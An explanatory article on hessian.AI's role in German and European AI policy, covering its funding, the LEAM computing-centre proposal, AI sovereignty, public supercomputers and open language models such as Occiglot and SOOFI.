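# hessian.AI in German and European AI policy: LEAM, sovereignty and open models

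## hessian.AI and its place in Hesse's AI strategy

hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, is a joint research centre of 13 universities in Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt and Darmstadt. Two computer scientists, Mira Mezini and Kristian Kersting, direct it together. The centre's members do basic research on AI, and its staff run computers for AI work, advise companies and help researchers to found new ones. The directors also take part in a political argument that reaches well beyond Hesse: whether Europe should train large AI models of its own, who should pay for the computing power, how open the models should be, and which rules should apply to them. One forum for that argument is LEAM (Large European AI Models), an initiative that the German AI Association started in 2021.

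### Foundation, form and money

The centre was founded in August 2020. *KI made in Hessen* (Hessische Staatskanzlei, 2022), the state chancellery's AI agenda, describes it as a centre around which all AI work in the state could develop, primarily for research but also for training young scientists and transferring results to companies. Twenty-two founding professors helped build the centre, and the state created 20 additional professorships across the member universities, which include research universities such as the Technical University of Darmstadt and universities of applied sciences such as Hochschule Darmstadt. Their shared programme is called the "third wave" of AI, meaning systems that adapt to new situations and work with people more as colleagues than as tools. The programme calls for rethinking computer science from hardware through databases to programming, which may help explain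 why the directors' public remarks deal with hardware as well as algorithms.

hessian.AI is a joint structure of the universities, whereas Hesse set up the AI Quality & Testing Hub, a testing and advice body, as a limited company. Thirteen institutions with their own leaderships back hessian.AI, so a remark by one of its directors does not automatically bind them all.

All the large sums on record are public money. The figures below come from *KI in Hessen* (2025), the Hessian state government's answer to a parliamentary inquiry, and from hessian.AI's press release *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI*.

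| Purpose | Payer | Sum in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up of the centre, 2020–2025 | State of Hesse | 39 million |
| AI Innovation Lab, located at the centre | State of Hesse | about 10 million |
| One of four national AI service centres | Federal research ministry | about 19 million |
| AI Startup Rising, a programme for founders | Federal economics ministry | about 5.2 million |

These sums total about 73 million euros, two thirds of it from Hesse. The federal government and Hesse together put 26.4 million euros into ATHENE, the cybersecurity research centre in Darmstadt, in 2024. Hesse pays 30 per cent of ATHENE's costs, or roughly 8 million euros for that year, while its funding to build up hessian.AI averages 6.5 million a year. The AI centre is a large item in the state's research budget for computing, but not an unusually large one.

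The 12 million euros in the title of the press release were probably an instalment of the build-up funding that the state had promised in 2022, when it spoke of "up to" 38 million euros over five years. Timon Gremmels, the science minister, and Kristina Sinemus, the digital minister, handed over the funding notice in Wiesbaden, probably in 2024, since Gremmels spoke in the present tense of a build-up phase from 2020 to 2024. Neither the release nor ProLOEWE's *Twelve million euros in funding for hessian.AI*, a shorter account from the network of projects in LOEWE, the state's research excellence programme, specifies which years the grant covers. If the grant had been extra money, the state's total would have been about 50 million euros, but Gremmels put it at 38 million for 2020 to 2024, and in June 2025 the government put it at 39 million for 2020 to 2025.

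The centre's future after the build-up phase is less clear. In June 2025, six months before the phase ended, the Hessian state government promised only to "closely accompany" the centre's development from 2026 and gave no funding figure.

### Foundation models, openness and the four layers of sovereignty

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known foundation models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which are often billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a large model can take thousands of specialised processors weeks or months, which few universities or medium-sized companies can afford.

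An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and the developer cannot switch it off remotely. An open-source model also comes with the code and enough information about the training data for others to study, change and rebuild it. Users of an open-weight model can keep running and adapting the old version, but they depend on the original developer for a successor trained from scratch. People often confuse the two terms. In its 2025 answer, the state government counted LLaMA, a language model from the American company Meta, among the "open source" models that researchers in Marburg prefer. Meta publishes LLaMA's weights but withholds the training data, so in the stricter usage LLaMA is an open-weight model.

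Hesse's AI Innovation Lab is an example of public compute, which is computing power for AI that the state pays for and opens to researchers and companies. In 2022 the government argued that start-ups and smaller firms struggle to get access to AI computers, and that a shared machine spares them the cost of buying their own. It noted that about 25 per cent of large manufacturers used AI at the time, against 15 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. The figures do not show how much of this gap comes from a lack of computers rather than a lack of staff, data or need.

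AI sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to build, run and change the AI it relies on without another's permission. A region can have this ability in one respect and lack it in another, so it helps to divide the term into four layers:

- **Chips**: the processors on which models train and run, and the ability to design and manufacture them.
- **Data centres**: the buildings, power supply, networks and machines, and control over who operates them.
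- **Models**: the weights, together with the data and skill to train a replacement.
- **Applications**: the programs that people actually use, such as a chatbot for tax officials.

The platform at the RheinMain University of Applied Sciences shows that an institution can control some layers of an AI system without controlling others. The university developed the platform and runs it on its own server, which removes information about the user from each query before passing it to outside services, including OpenAI's language models. The university controls the application and protects its users' identities, but it does not control the model and would need a replacement if OpenAI withdrew its service.

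### Hesse's AI policy from 2022 to 2026

Three government documents set out the policy, and they differ in scope. The agenda of 2022 is the broadest. In it the government set itself five fields of action:

1. promoting AI innovation and applications
2. strengthening AI research and teaching
3. raising interest in AI and skills in using it
4. developing AI in public administration
5. building sustainable computing infrastructure for AI

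The government listed hessian.AI as an existing asset in four of them, all except public administration. It also wanted hessian.AI to partner with the AI Quality & Testing Hub and work closely with ZEVEDI, the state's centre for the ethical and legal questions of digitalisation.

Besides the money for hessian.AI, the Hessische Staatskanzlei listed 8.7 million euros for ZEVEDI until the end of 2023 and 40 million for Distr@l, a funding programme for digital products, from 2020 to 2024. Its targets were less specific, and it is hard to see what result would count as missing them. By 2030 "KI made in Hessen" was to be an internationally recognised brand, and hessian.AI was to attract students and professors from abroad.

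The second document is the government's June 2025 reply to more than 150 questions on AI. The FDP, the liberal party then in opposition, had submitted them in parliament in October 2024. The government called hessian.AI a "central building block" of the state's AI landscape and credited it with the professorships and the AI Innovation Lab. It also linked openness to sovereignty, writing that to avoid dependence on single suppliers, the administration should in future pay particular attention to binding open standards for AI models, interfaces and data formats, for instance on the open-source principle.

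The FDP opened its inquiry with praise for what AI can do and did not attack the AI policy, but in several questions it asked for evidence of value for money, and the government's replies were thin. The government declined to estimate AI investment in the administration over the next five years, saying the technology moves too fast for a serious figure. It could not quantify savings from AI in the tax administration. It also could not determine total spending on AI research, because universities pay for part of it from their general budgets. Some of this is reasonable, since many projects were still pilots and research rarely produces returns within three years. Still, the government cannot easily show that its agenda has worked without knowing what it spends or saves, and the same gap makes it difficult to judge what the 39 million euros for hessian.AI have achieved.

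The third document is the *KI-Strategie für die hessische Landesverwaltung*, a strategy for the state's own administration that the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation published in August 2026. It covers what AI civil servants use and how they learn to use it, so it takes up only the fourth field of the 2022 agenda, in which hessian.AI had no listed role. The strategy does not mention the centre by name, but this is not a demotion, since research policy is outside its scope. The ministry wants to use the capacities of the state's "AI ecosystem" for the administration as well as for research and start-ups, where this is sensible and economical. It suggests using computing resources for tests and pilot projects, which hessian.AI's machines could provide.

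The ministry set out a vision for 2030, promised an action plan with regular updates, and scheduled an evaluation for 2028, but it gave no funding figures. It also said the state will give priority to AI components that come from the EU or are available as open source. If officials count open-weight models as open source, as the government did a year earlier, an American or Chinese model with published weights would qualify, and the rule would create little demand for a new European one.

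The ministry takes a similar approach to digital sovereignty, which it defines chiefly as the ability to exchange components. It asks for more sovereignty the deeper an AI system reaches into the administration's work. It wants systems for confidential matters to run on the state's own premises, but allows a public cloud where the risk is acceptable. A ministry can keep components exchangeable by having two suppliers available and using open data formats, without owning a data centre or training a model. This costs less than being able to build and run AI independently, and it protects against a single supplier raising its prices or withdrawing. It gives less protection if all the suitable suppliers are in one foreign country and its government restricts them together.

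### The directors' account and the centre's interest

When the state handed over the 12 million euros, Mezini called the operation of powerful AI computers a "necessary prerequisite" for leading research, start-ups and the transfer of knowledge to companies. "In this way, we are strengthening the state's digital sovereignty", she added. On the same occasion, Kersting argued that by training language models such as Occiglot, the centre had built up the expertise needed to create new ones that comply with the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI according to risk. Occiglot is a project that aims to cover all 24 official languages of the European Union, according to the centre's report *Hessen’s Science Minister visits hessian.AI*.

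Of the four layers, Mezini's remark holds best for data centres, because researchers and firms in Hesse can use machines in Darmstadt without renting them from a foreign cloud company. It does not apply to the chips inside those machines. The benefit to the administration is so far indirect, since the 2026 strategy describes test and pilot use before systems move elsewhere for daily operation. Kersting's argument concerns the model layer and supports the claim that people in Hesse know how to train a model. It does not show whether the state or its companies need a new one, given the open-weight models they can already download.

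Both directors were speaking at the handover of a grant to their own centre, which depends largely on state money and so gains when the state accepts that public computing power and home-grown models are necessary. The ministers beside them had a policy to defend. The claims may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake. According to the release, members of the centre had won ten European Research Council grants and two Alexander von Humboldt professorships, none of which are awarded by Hesse or the centre. These awards are good evidence of scientific quality, but not of sovereignty. Assessing sovereignty would require knowing how many companies use the computers, what they use them for, and what they would have done otherwise.

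### How far a statement commits the centre

The directors of hessian.AI have stated their views on AI policy publicly in several forms, some of which are better evidence of the centre's own position than others. The centre is most clearly committed to what it publishes in its own name, such as the description at the end of the grant announcement, which credits it with a significant contribution to "digital sovereignty". It is almost as clearly committed to directors' quotations in such releases, because it chose to publish them. But these quotations are short, shaped by the occasion, and rarely mention conditions or drawbacks.

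Testimony to a parliament is usually the fullest source, because the witness has to address a particular bill and can expect questions from people who disagree. The main case is Kersting's testimony to the Hessian state parliament in November 2025, which commits him, and commits the centre only as far as he spoke on its behalf. A signed paper likewise commits the people who sign it, and an institute's name after a signature often only identifies the signatory. Joint papers also tend to be compromises, so a signature is good evidence of agreement with the main demand but weaker evidence of agreement with each detail. An interview can show how a director thinks, but it is a poor guide to what 13 universities have agreed, because colleagues do not approve the wording and editors may shorten the replies.

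Membership of an alliance such as LEAM is good evidence that a member supports the general aim, but weaker evidence that it agrees with any single point. The member may well have argued against a particular sum or clause before the alliance published it.

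## The case for training large AI models in Europe, and the LEAM initiative

LEAM began as a lobbying initiative in 2021 and became a costed plan for a computing centre in January 2023. It belongs to the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband). hessian.AI does not run it, and Kristian Kersting's part in it is smaller than his later statements on European AI might suggest.

### From launch to feasibility study

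On 30 June 2021 the association's president, Jörg Bienert, presented LEAM at the European AI Forum, a meeting that AI associations from eight countries had organised. In its launch statement, the KI Bundesverband (2021) named six things Europe would need:

- large training datasets that comply with European data protection law
- continued support for research
- computing centres on the scale of the big cloud companies
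- organisations that can keep improving a model
- free access to the models as open source
- tests of whether the models meet European values

Seventeen months before ChatGPT was released, Bienert feared that American and Chinese models would soon replace other kinds of AI and leave European companies dependent on them.

That autumn, while the parties were holding exploratory talks on forming a new federal government, the association invited researchers and companies to a workshop in Berlin. The workshop led to KI Bundesverband's *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021), a release whose central demand was an energy-efficient computing infrastructure that universities, industry and start-ups could share. It ends with 17 names under a single heading for workshop participants and supporters, including Kersting's, with TU Darmstadt as his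 institution. He may have attended the workshop or only supported the initiative, and his entry does not commit hessian.AI to anything.

A concept paper of June 2022 estimated that a dedicated AI computing centre would cost about 300 million euros to build and about 20 million a year to run. The federal economics ministry then commissioned KI Bundesverband to study whether the plan was feasible. The study, *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, appeared in January 2023. Eight partners worked on it, including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, two law firms and several AI companies. Neither hessian.AI nor TU Darmstadt was a partner. The study mentions Darmstadt as a possible site because the GSI research centre there confirmed that its data centre, the Green IT Cube, could house the machine.

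### The machine and its price

The proposed machine, modelled on Nvidia's supercomputer Selene, would have had about 4,500 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most large models. On a machine of that size, one training run for a model as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, takes about seven to ten days. The planners judged this enough to catch up with where the American cloud companies were at the time.

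| Item | Cost over four years, in million euros |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 260.0 |
| Electricity | 77.3 |
| Staff (60 people) | 36.0 |
| Rack space and offices | 6.2 |
| **Total** | **379.5** |

EU rules on state aid limited how much of this the centre could earn back. A publicly funded LEAM institute would have had to reserve 80 per cent of the machine's capacity for research and open-source development, by universities or companies, and could have sold the other 20 per cent. The KI Bundesverband expected sales at a cost price of 2.25 euros per GPU-hour to bring in about 14.5 million euros a year, although its figures for price and hours multiply to 17.7 million. Even with the higher figure, and about 5 million from consulting and model training services, the centre would have earned less than a quarter of its yearly costs of 95 million. The state or patient investors would have had to pay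 the rest.

The evidence of demand is weaker than the published percentages make it look. The association sent its main survey to 398 recipients, 373 of them its own members, and 71 firms (18 per cent) replied. Nine in ten of those firms already used AI. About two thirds used foundation models or planned to, and 46 of the 56 that answered the question attached great importance to a German and European "ecosystem" around such models. The respondents were mostly small AI companies and largely members of the association, which had itself proposed the centre, so their answers are a poor guide to German business as a whole.

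Some of the answers also count against LEAM's conclusion. When the association asked 24 firms that did not yet use foundation models what would have to change, 14 named open-source models, 14 named low costs and only six named European models. In interviews, large companies said they did not want to build foundation models; they wanted to adapt existing ones without sending sensitive data out of Europe. An open-weight model from anywhere would meet much of that need. Bayer, the pharmaceutical company, did give a reason for training on European data, saying that models trained on American patients' scans do not always work as well on European patients.

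### The government's reply

In March 2023 the federal government answered questions about the plan from the AfD, a right-wing opposition party. In its reply, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, the government called the figure of 300 million euros plausible and agreed that suppliers from outside Europe dominated the market. But it rejected the association's view that a lack of computing power acutely threatened Germany's digital sovereignty in AI. It promised no money, but was still examining how it might support LEAM and was considering existing data centres and others under construction.

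The government also pointed to four AI service centres, which the research ministry was funding with 55 million euros until 2025. hessian.AI hosts one of them, so it was already drawing on a smaller and more dispersed programme while LEAM was asking for one large machine.

In July 2025, OECD's *LEAM* (2025), an entry in an international policy database, still listed the initiative as "proposed or under development". At about the same time, the association published another appeal, KI Bundesverband's *KI-Infrastruktur für das Training großer Modelle in Deutschland* (2025). The appeal's overview of European computing power includes large commercial data centres and the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, but no LEAM centre. Kersting is one of its 13 named authors, again under TU Darmstadt, which is much better evidence of his own view than the 2021 list.

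### Four claims

The argument behind these papers runs in four steps:

1. Large models will underlie much of the economy.
2. Whoever controls the models sets the terms for everyone who uses them.
3. Foreign companies or governments can withdraw access or raise the price.
4. Europe can build competitive models if the state shares the cost.

### How much will rest on large models

The technical case for a shared base model is good because adapting a model costs much less than training one. The KI Bundesverband estimated that a company could adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to 100,000 of its own examples in a few hours on a single GPU. One public investment could therefore serve thousands of firms.

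According to the same paper, however, much industrial AI, such as visual quality inspection or demand forecasting, is trained on a company's own data and does not start from a language model. Robotics probably needs one or two orders of magnitude less computing power than a large language model. The paper estimates that training a humanoid robot in a complex skill takes two to four days on 512 GPUs. If German industry mainly needs AI of this kind, it needs large language models less than LEAM's supporters assume.

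*Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper that Kersting co-signed, predicts that robotics will get its own foundation models, which would combine perception, planning and action. That may happen, but it would be an argument for training robotics models, which is a different project from building a European rival to ChatGPT. The claim is stronger for office work, software and public administration, where most of the material is text.

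### Who sets the terms

In his foreword to the feasibility study, Bienert compared large models to Google's search engine. He argued that companies have come to depend on Google's advertising, maps and browser, and accept this because they trust Google. He asked what would happen if Elon Musk bought it. Binnig and colleagues add dangers specific to AI: a foreign model could bring another country's legal assumptions into decisions on social benefits, or misdiagnose patients unlike those in its training data.

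One objection to the case for training models in Europe is that Europe can set terms by law, whoever trains them. Binnig and colleagues reply that comparable rules elsewhere in the IT industry had little effect on the world market or on the success of European companies. This answers the objection only in part, because a law can force an American supplier to protect European users' data even if it doesn't produce a leading European company.

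Competition is another answer, because a customer with several good suppliers can refuse bad terms. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also controls its costs, data and timing, although it cannot change how the developer trained the model. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) quotes a similar view from Bernhard Rohleder, head of the digital industry association Bitkom, who defines a sovereign country as one that has substantial abilities of its own in key technologies and can choose freely where to buy the rest. By that definition, Germany needs some strength in AI and a choice of suppliers, but it does not need to lead at every layer from chips to applications. The claim about control is therefore strongest for the most capable closed models, which only a few companies offer.

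### The withdrawal of June 2026

Until 2026 the danger of losing access was mostly hypothetical. On 12 June that year, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Kaufmann reported that the order shut out all foreign users on national security grounds, and that people considered the models particularly good at finding weaknesses in software. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, warned that a country that does not help shape such technology could quickly end up "among the victims".

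The episode shows that a foreign government can cut off European users at short notice, even if the supplier wants to keep selling. A contract with a friendly company does not protect against this. However, the interruption lasted 19 days and affected two models from one company. It is not evidence about price rises, and it does not show that a longer ban is likely.

It is also less clear what a European model would have changed. The open German model that Kersting and his co-authors called for in 2025 would have kept running, which matters to a hospital or tax office that has built a service on it. But it probably would not have replaced models valued for outperforming others at a difficult task, and a foreign open-weight model, downloaded in advance, would have kept running too. The events of June 2026 are good evidence that important services need a model under local control, but weaker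 evidence that Europe must train that model from scratch. The second conclusion also requires believing that foreign developers may stop publishing good weights, or that Europe will lose the skill to judge and improve them.

Training models in Europe would reduce dependence on the United States without ending it. LEAM based its calculation on Nvidia processors, and Binnig and colleagues concede that data-centre technology still comes mainly from the United States. The US government could restrict chips as it restricted models. But processors already installed in Jülich or Darmstadt would keep working after an export ban, whereas access to a model that runs on an American company's servers can end the same day.

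### Whether Europe can afford to compete

This is the weakest step in the argument, and it has become weaker since 2023. The feasibility study's planners expected about 4,500 GPUs to bring Germany level with the American cloud companies. By September 2025, Binnig and colleagues were calling for "AI gigafactories", the EU's term for very large AI data centres, each with at least 100,000 processors and a price of 3 to 5 billion euros. The number of chips proposed had risen more than twentyfold in under three years. A state trying to catch up has to budget for the computing capacity the leaders will have when its own machine is ready.

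The European models that the KI Bundesverband considered real improvements in 2023 had appeared 15 to 24 months after GPT-3. Binnig and colleagues put the development cycle for models and their software at 12 to 18 months, so a delay of that length leaves a developer at least one generation behind. German researchers who answered the association's survey considered the country competitive in expertise and training, but behind the United States and China in data and hardware as well as funding, so money alone would not close the gap. The publicly funded LEAM institute would also have been limited to public-sector salary scales, which is one reason the plan included a separate service company that could pay market rates.

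Binnig and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that Germany will spend the money either way, on its own infrastructure or on American and Chinese suppliers. A customer pays for a model that already works and can switch when a better one appears, while a builder pays years in advance for a model that may perform poorly. But building a model also trains engineers, which subscribing to one does not.

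The claim is more plausible if "competitive" means useful rather than leading. The KI Bundesverband estimated the computing needed for an open German model of 70 to 100 billion parameters, based on the American model Llama 3 70B. One training run would take 7.7 million GPU-hours, or about 65 days on 5,000 modern processors, and preparing the data would take about 2 million more GPU-hours. Germany could afford that. But Binnig and colleagues themselves dismissed Luminous Supreme, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, as much smaller than its American rivals.

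### Kersting in March and September 2025

In a March 2025 interview about Europe's chances in AI, *We are at the very forefront of research* (Lüber, 2025), Kersting questioned whether "building ever bigger models is the best approach", though he did not reject large foundation models. He noted that companies increasingly want specific solutions, such as automatic replies to customers or checks on forms, and argued that smaller systems can match larger ones if developers divide a task into parts. He thought Europe was ahead of the United States and China in turning AI into applications, and he cited its industrial data as an advantage. But he said that even small models need training, and that Europe lacked efficient infrastructure for it.

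Kersting had a financial interest in Aleph Alpha, one of his examples. Lüber discloses that Kersting is a seed investor in the company and heads a laboratory at TU Darmstadt that it funds. When asked why Aleph Alpha had not produced a rival to the leading American models, Kersting pointed to the difference in investment and defended the company's strategy of building smaller, more specific models.

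*Cybernation Deutschland*, dated 30 September 2025, strikes a different tone. Its seven signatories want Germany to join the leading AI nations by 2030, and they write that whoever controls the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, sets the rules of the digital world. They warn against settling for "niche technologies" such as adapting models to particular fields, or for the role of a user and keeper of valuable data. Their timetable includes:

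- a public-private partnership for gigafactories by mid-2026
- a national AI council and strategy by the end of 2026
- an independent German AI agency by the end of 2027
- the first gigafactory by the end of 2028, and at least two by the end of 2030, along with ten or more regional centres

Three of the seven signatories, Carsten Binnig, Jan Peters and Kersting, list hessian.AI among their affiliations, along with DFKI and TU Darmstadt. Kersting's co-director, Mira Mezini, did not sign, and the paper is not a resolution of the centre. Parts of it come from a newspaper article that two other signatories, Haya Schulmann and Michael Waidner, had published a month earlier, so some of its wording may not reflect Kersting's priorities. The signatories praised hessian.AI and asked for stable funding for successful research centres, from which they would benefit themselves. But they also went against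 local interest by recommending Jülich, in North Rhine-Westphalia, as the operator of a gigafactory.

The two positions are largely compatible, since someone who believes that Europe's strength is in applications can still want the base model to be European. In both places Kersting wants more computing power in Europe and more use of its industrial data. The association's 2025 paper connects the two positions by proposing that Germany train one open base model, which companies would adapt to their own tasks.

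A disagreement about scale remains. Someone who doubts the value of ever bigger models has less reason to want data centres with 100,000 processors, and the skill at specialised applications that Kersting praised in March is close to what the roadmap calls a niche. He may have changed his mind in six months, or accepted a joint text that was more ambitious than his own view. His support for public computing power and for training models in Europe is well established, but it is unclear whether he thinks Europe must compete at the frontier.

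### The Commission's turn towards industry

The European Commission has since moved closer to the position in the March interview than to the one in the roadmap. In February 2025 it announced the gigafactories as places to develop frontier models. By the autumn of 2026 its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who also holds a leading post at Siemens, was arguing that Europe should put less effort into competing with American and Chinese frontier models and more into using AI in industry. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed this view on 16 September. She said that Europe does not have to develop the frontier technology to gain the most value from it, but she still wanted European computing capacity, above all for national security.

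The tender for the gigafactories was still open in early November 2026, and the Commission faces an awkward question about what they are for. The KI Bundesverband had argued in 2025 that only training large foundation models requires thousands of processors in one place, while companies can adapt models on a few GPUs and suppliers can run them in smaller data centres near their users. If that is right, Europe would lose much of its reason to build gigafactories if it gave up frontier training. It would also rely on continued access to other countries' best models, and Washington had interrupted such access in June.

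## Open models and public computing power

While LEAM's supporters were asking for a machine with 4,500 processors, hessian.AI was installing one with 632. The centre has since added a second machine and joined a larger project in Jülich. Researchers from Darmstadt have also helped build two families of open language models, Occiglot and SOOFI. Their work shows how much of an AI system a publicly funded group in Germany can build itself and how much it still takes from others.

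### The computers in Darmstadt

hessian.AI presented its first supercomputer in June 2023 and named it fortytwo, after the answer to everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. According to the centre's release *Supercomputer for cutting-edge AI research in Hesse*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 632 Nvidia A100 processors, and it reached about 8 petaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It stands in the Green IT Cube, the Darmstadt data centre that LEAM's planners had considered for their own machine. Three Hessian ministries and the federal research ministry provided much of the 14.5 million euros for the project.

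The successor, fortythree, followed in November 2024 with 280 newer Nvidia H100 processors, funded by the same ministries. It ranked 108th on the Top500, a half-yearly list of the world's fastest computers, and eighth in Germany. On its *Infrastructure* page, the centre puts the total investment at about 30 million euros. Part of that sum is already included in the grants to the AI Innovation Lab and the federal service centre.

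Researchers use the machines through the centre's own AI Lab. Companies can apply to the state-funded AI Innovation Lab. According to the employers' association Hessenmetall, this lab offers computing time to small and medium-sized firms, start-ups and public bodies. It also has a "test before invest" scheme that lets firms try a demonstration system that looks up documents before it answers. The federal service centre, hessian.AISC, which opened at the end of 2022, also provides access to the machines.

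The federal research ministry has extended the service centre's funding until 2027. In *Federal funding for hessian.AI Service Center until 2027*, hessian.AI lists 18 live training courses in 2025, 12 models, and joint projects with partners such as the Städel art museum in Frankfurt and LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open datasets. These numbers show that the centre is active, but its announcements do not include how much computing time companies used or what they paid for it.

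Kersting said fortytwo could be the cornerstone of a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and could help Europe shape an "Artificial Reason" that reflects its values. He also said that companies can use the machine before they buy their own, and that it helps the centre attract and keep researchers. These practical reasons are better supported. At CERN, more than twenty countries share equipment that none of them would build alone, whereas Hesse could afford fortytwo with some federal help.

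When fortythree started, Kersting spoke of climate research, renewable energy and resource management, and Mezini praised its efficient cooling. The users that hessian.AI named in *hessian.AI’s supercomputer ‘fortythree’ starts operation and achieves top position* have narrower aims. The start-up CHAMELAION translates videos and matches the speakers' lip movements to the new language, and UnvAil trains models to diagnose prostate cancer. Such work is a good argument for moderately sized machines. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) similarly argue in *European Public AI Policy Brief* that many public-interest applications do not need extreme amounts of computing power. They want public data centres to serve many kinds of customers instead of a single large one.

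### The JUPITER AI Factory

For larger jobs, hessian.AI has joined the JUPITER AI Factory, a 55 million euro project around the supercomputer in Jülich. JUPITER is an exascale machine, capable of at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, over a hundred times the measured speed of fortytwo. EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, funds the project with the federal research ministry, a ministry in North Rhine-Westphalia and three in Hesse. Start-ups, established companies, public bodies and researchers can apply for the AI Factory's services. hessian.AI leads the work on education, culture and media, but its release, *55 million euro project for AI innovation in Europe*, does not state hessian.AI's share of the money.

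Mezini said easier access to such a computer would help companies and research institutions, for instance by making AI-generated code more secure and correct. Kersting wanted start-ups and smaller firms to innovate faster. He suggested offering LlavaGuard, a tool from his side of the project for checking training data, as a service. Neither mentioned training a large European model, although the release lists that among the computer's uses.

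### Occiglot

In April 2024, researchers at DFKI and hessian.AI released the first Occiglot models. They built them by further training Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, on text in more languages. According to DFKI's *Occiglot* (2024), they used 700 billion additional tokens (words or parts of words). They used about a billion more for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

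The team published ten models covering English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Some handle two languages and others all five, and each comes with and without instruction tuning. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change them, even commercially. Most of the ideas came from DFKI's laboratories in Darmstadt and Berlin, and hessian.AI provided computing time on fortytwo.

DFKI announced the models without any test results, so the release shows that the team could train them, but not that they were better than Mistral's. The release covered five of the EU's 24 official languages, and the team had collected about a trillion tokens of non-English text for the others. Kersting has cited Occiglot as proof that the centre has the expertise to create new language models. It is good evidence that the team can adapt a model, but Mistral had already done the most expensive part of creating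 one.

At the release, he said he expected surprises from future models, "whether open or proprietary". He asked for computing infrastructure and for models that companies could afford to use, but did not argue for openness as a principle.

### SOOFI

Researchers in the SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) consortium trained a model from scratch. The KI Bundesverband coordinates the consortium, which includes DFKI, two Fraunhofer institutes, four universities and two start-ups. The federal economics ministry provided 20 million euros until July 2026, according to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe*.

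When the KI Bundesverband announced SOOFI in November 2025, it listed Kersting as representing only TU Darmstadt. By June 2026, hessian.AI had put its name beside the university's in *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*. The project's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), lists Kersting as an adviser, and four of the 11 core team members work at TU Darmstadt. hessian.AI is therefore more clearly committed to SOOFI than it ever was to LEAM.

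The original target was a model with around 100 billion parameters, according to Deutsche Telekom (2025), which won the contract to supply the computing power. The first model, Soofi S, has 31.6 billion. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the network contains many specialised parts but uses only a few of them for each token. About 3.2 billion parameters are active at a time, so it needs about as much computing power to run as a much smaller model.

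The team trained it on 26.7 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, in Telekom's data centre in Munich. The technical report, which is the better source, gives a maximum of 512 Nvidia B200s, while *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) gives up to 1,024 processors. The run took about 253,000 processor-hours. Even at an assumed price of 10 euros an hour, more than four times what LEAM's planners had expected to charge, that would cost about 2.5 million euros. Telekom described its contract as worth "tens of millions", so this run probably used only a small part of it. It is hard to see how a contract of that size fits into a 20 million euro project, unless computing took nearly all the money or some of it came from elsewhere.

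Droste and colleagues built Soofi S on the unchanged architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and by their figures Nvidia's published datasets supplied roughly 19 of the 23 trillion tokens prepared for the first phase of training. Their main contribution was to raise the share of German to 7 per cent in the first phase and 15 per cent in the second. In Nvidia's data mix, all languages other than English together make up 5 per cent. They also licensed an archive of 916 German newspapers and trade journals.

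The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S scored 15 points higher than Nvidia's model in German language proficiency, with no loss in English. Among models with published training data, Soofi S had the highest average scores, 1.5 points ahead of the American Olmo 3 in English and 5.9 points ahead of the Swiss Apertus in German. The consortium ran the tests itself but has published about 152,000 individual results for others to check.

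The model also has clear weaknesses. In German competition mathematics it scored 56, against 76.5 for a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a test of finding the most frequent words in a long text, it was right only about 3 per cent of the time once the text passed 32,000 tokens, while Nvidia's model scored at least 60 per cent.

By late summer 2026 the release was still incomplete. Users could download the model after accepting access conditions, but in August Soofi described it as a preview for research and development and promised a permissive licence later. Versions for dialogue and step-by-step reasoning were in testing, and the consortium had begun training a larger model, Soofi L.

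### OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA

OpenEuroLLM, one of two European projects with broader aims, brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres to build open models in 35 languages and publish the training data. heise online's *Language model* gives its budget as 37.4 million euros, of which 20.6 million comes from the EU. The total budget is nearly twice SOOFI's grant, but the consortium has to spread its effort over many more languages and partners.

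After a year, the OpenEuroLLM project had produced test models with 2 billion parameters and planned one with 8 billion for the summer of 2026, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM*. The project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, said that finding enough computing power for the final models remained a significant challenge, even though the project had secured time on four European supercomputers. SOOFI built a larger model sooner by concentrating on two languages, reusing Nvidia's design and buying time in a commercial data centre.

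The most ambitious project is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose it to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is the use of up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Commission expects the model to be at the forefront of AI worldwide, but this is untested because the consortium won with a proposal.

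### How long training takes: an illustration

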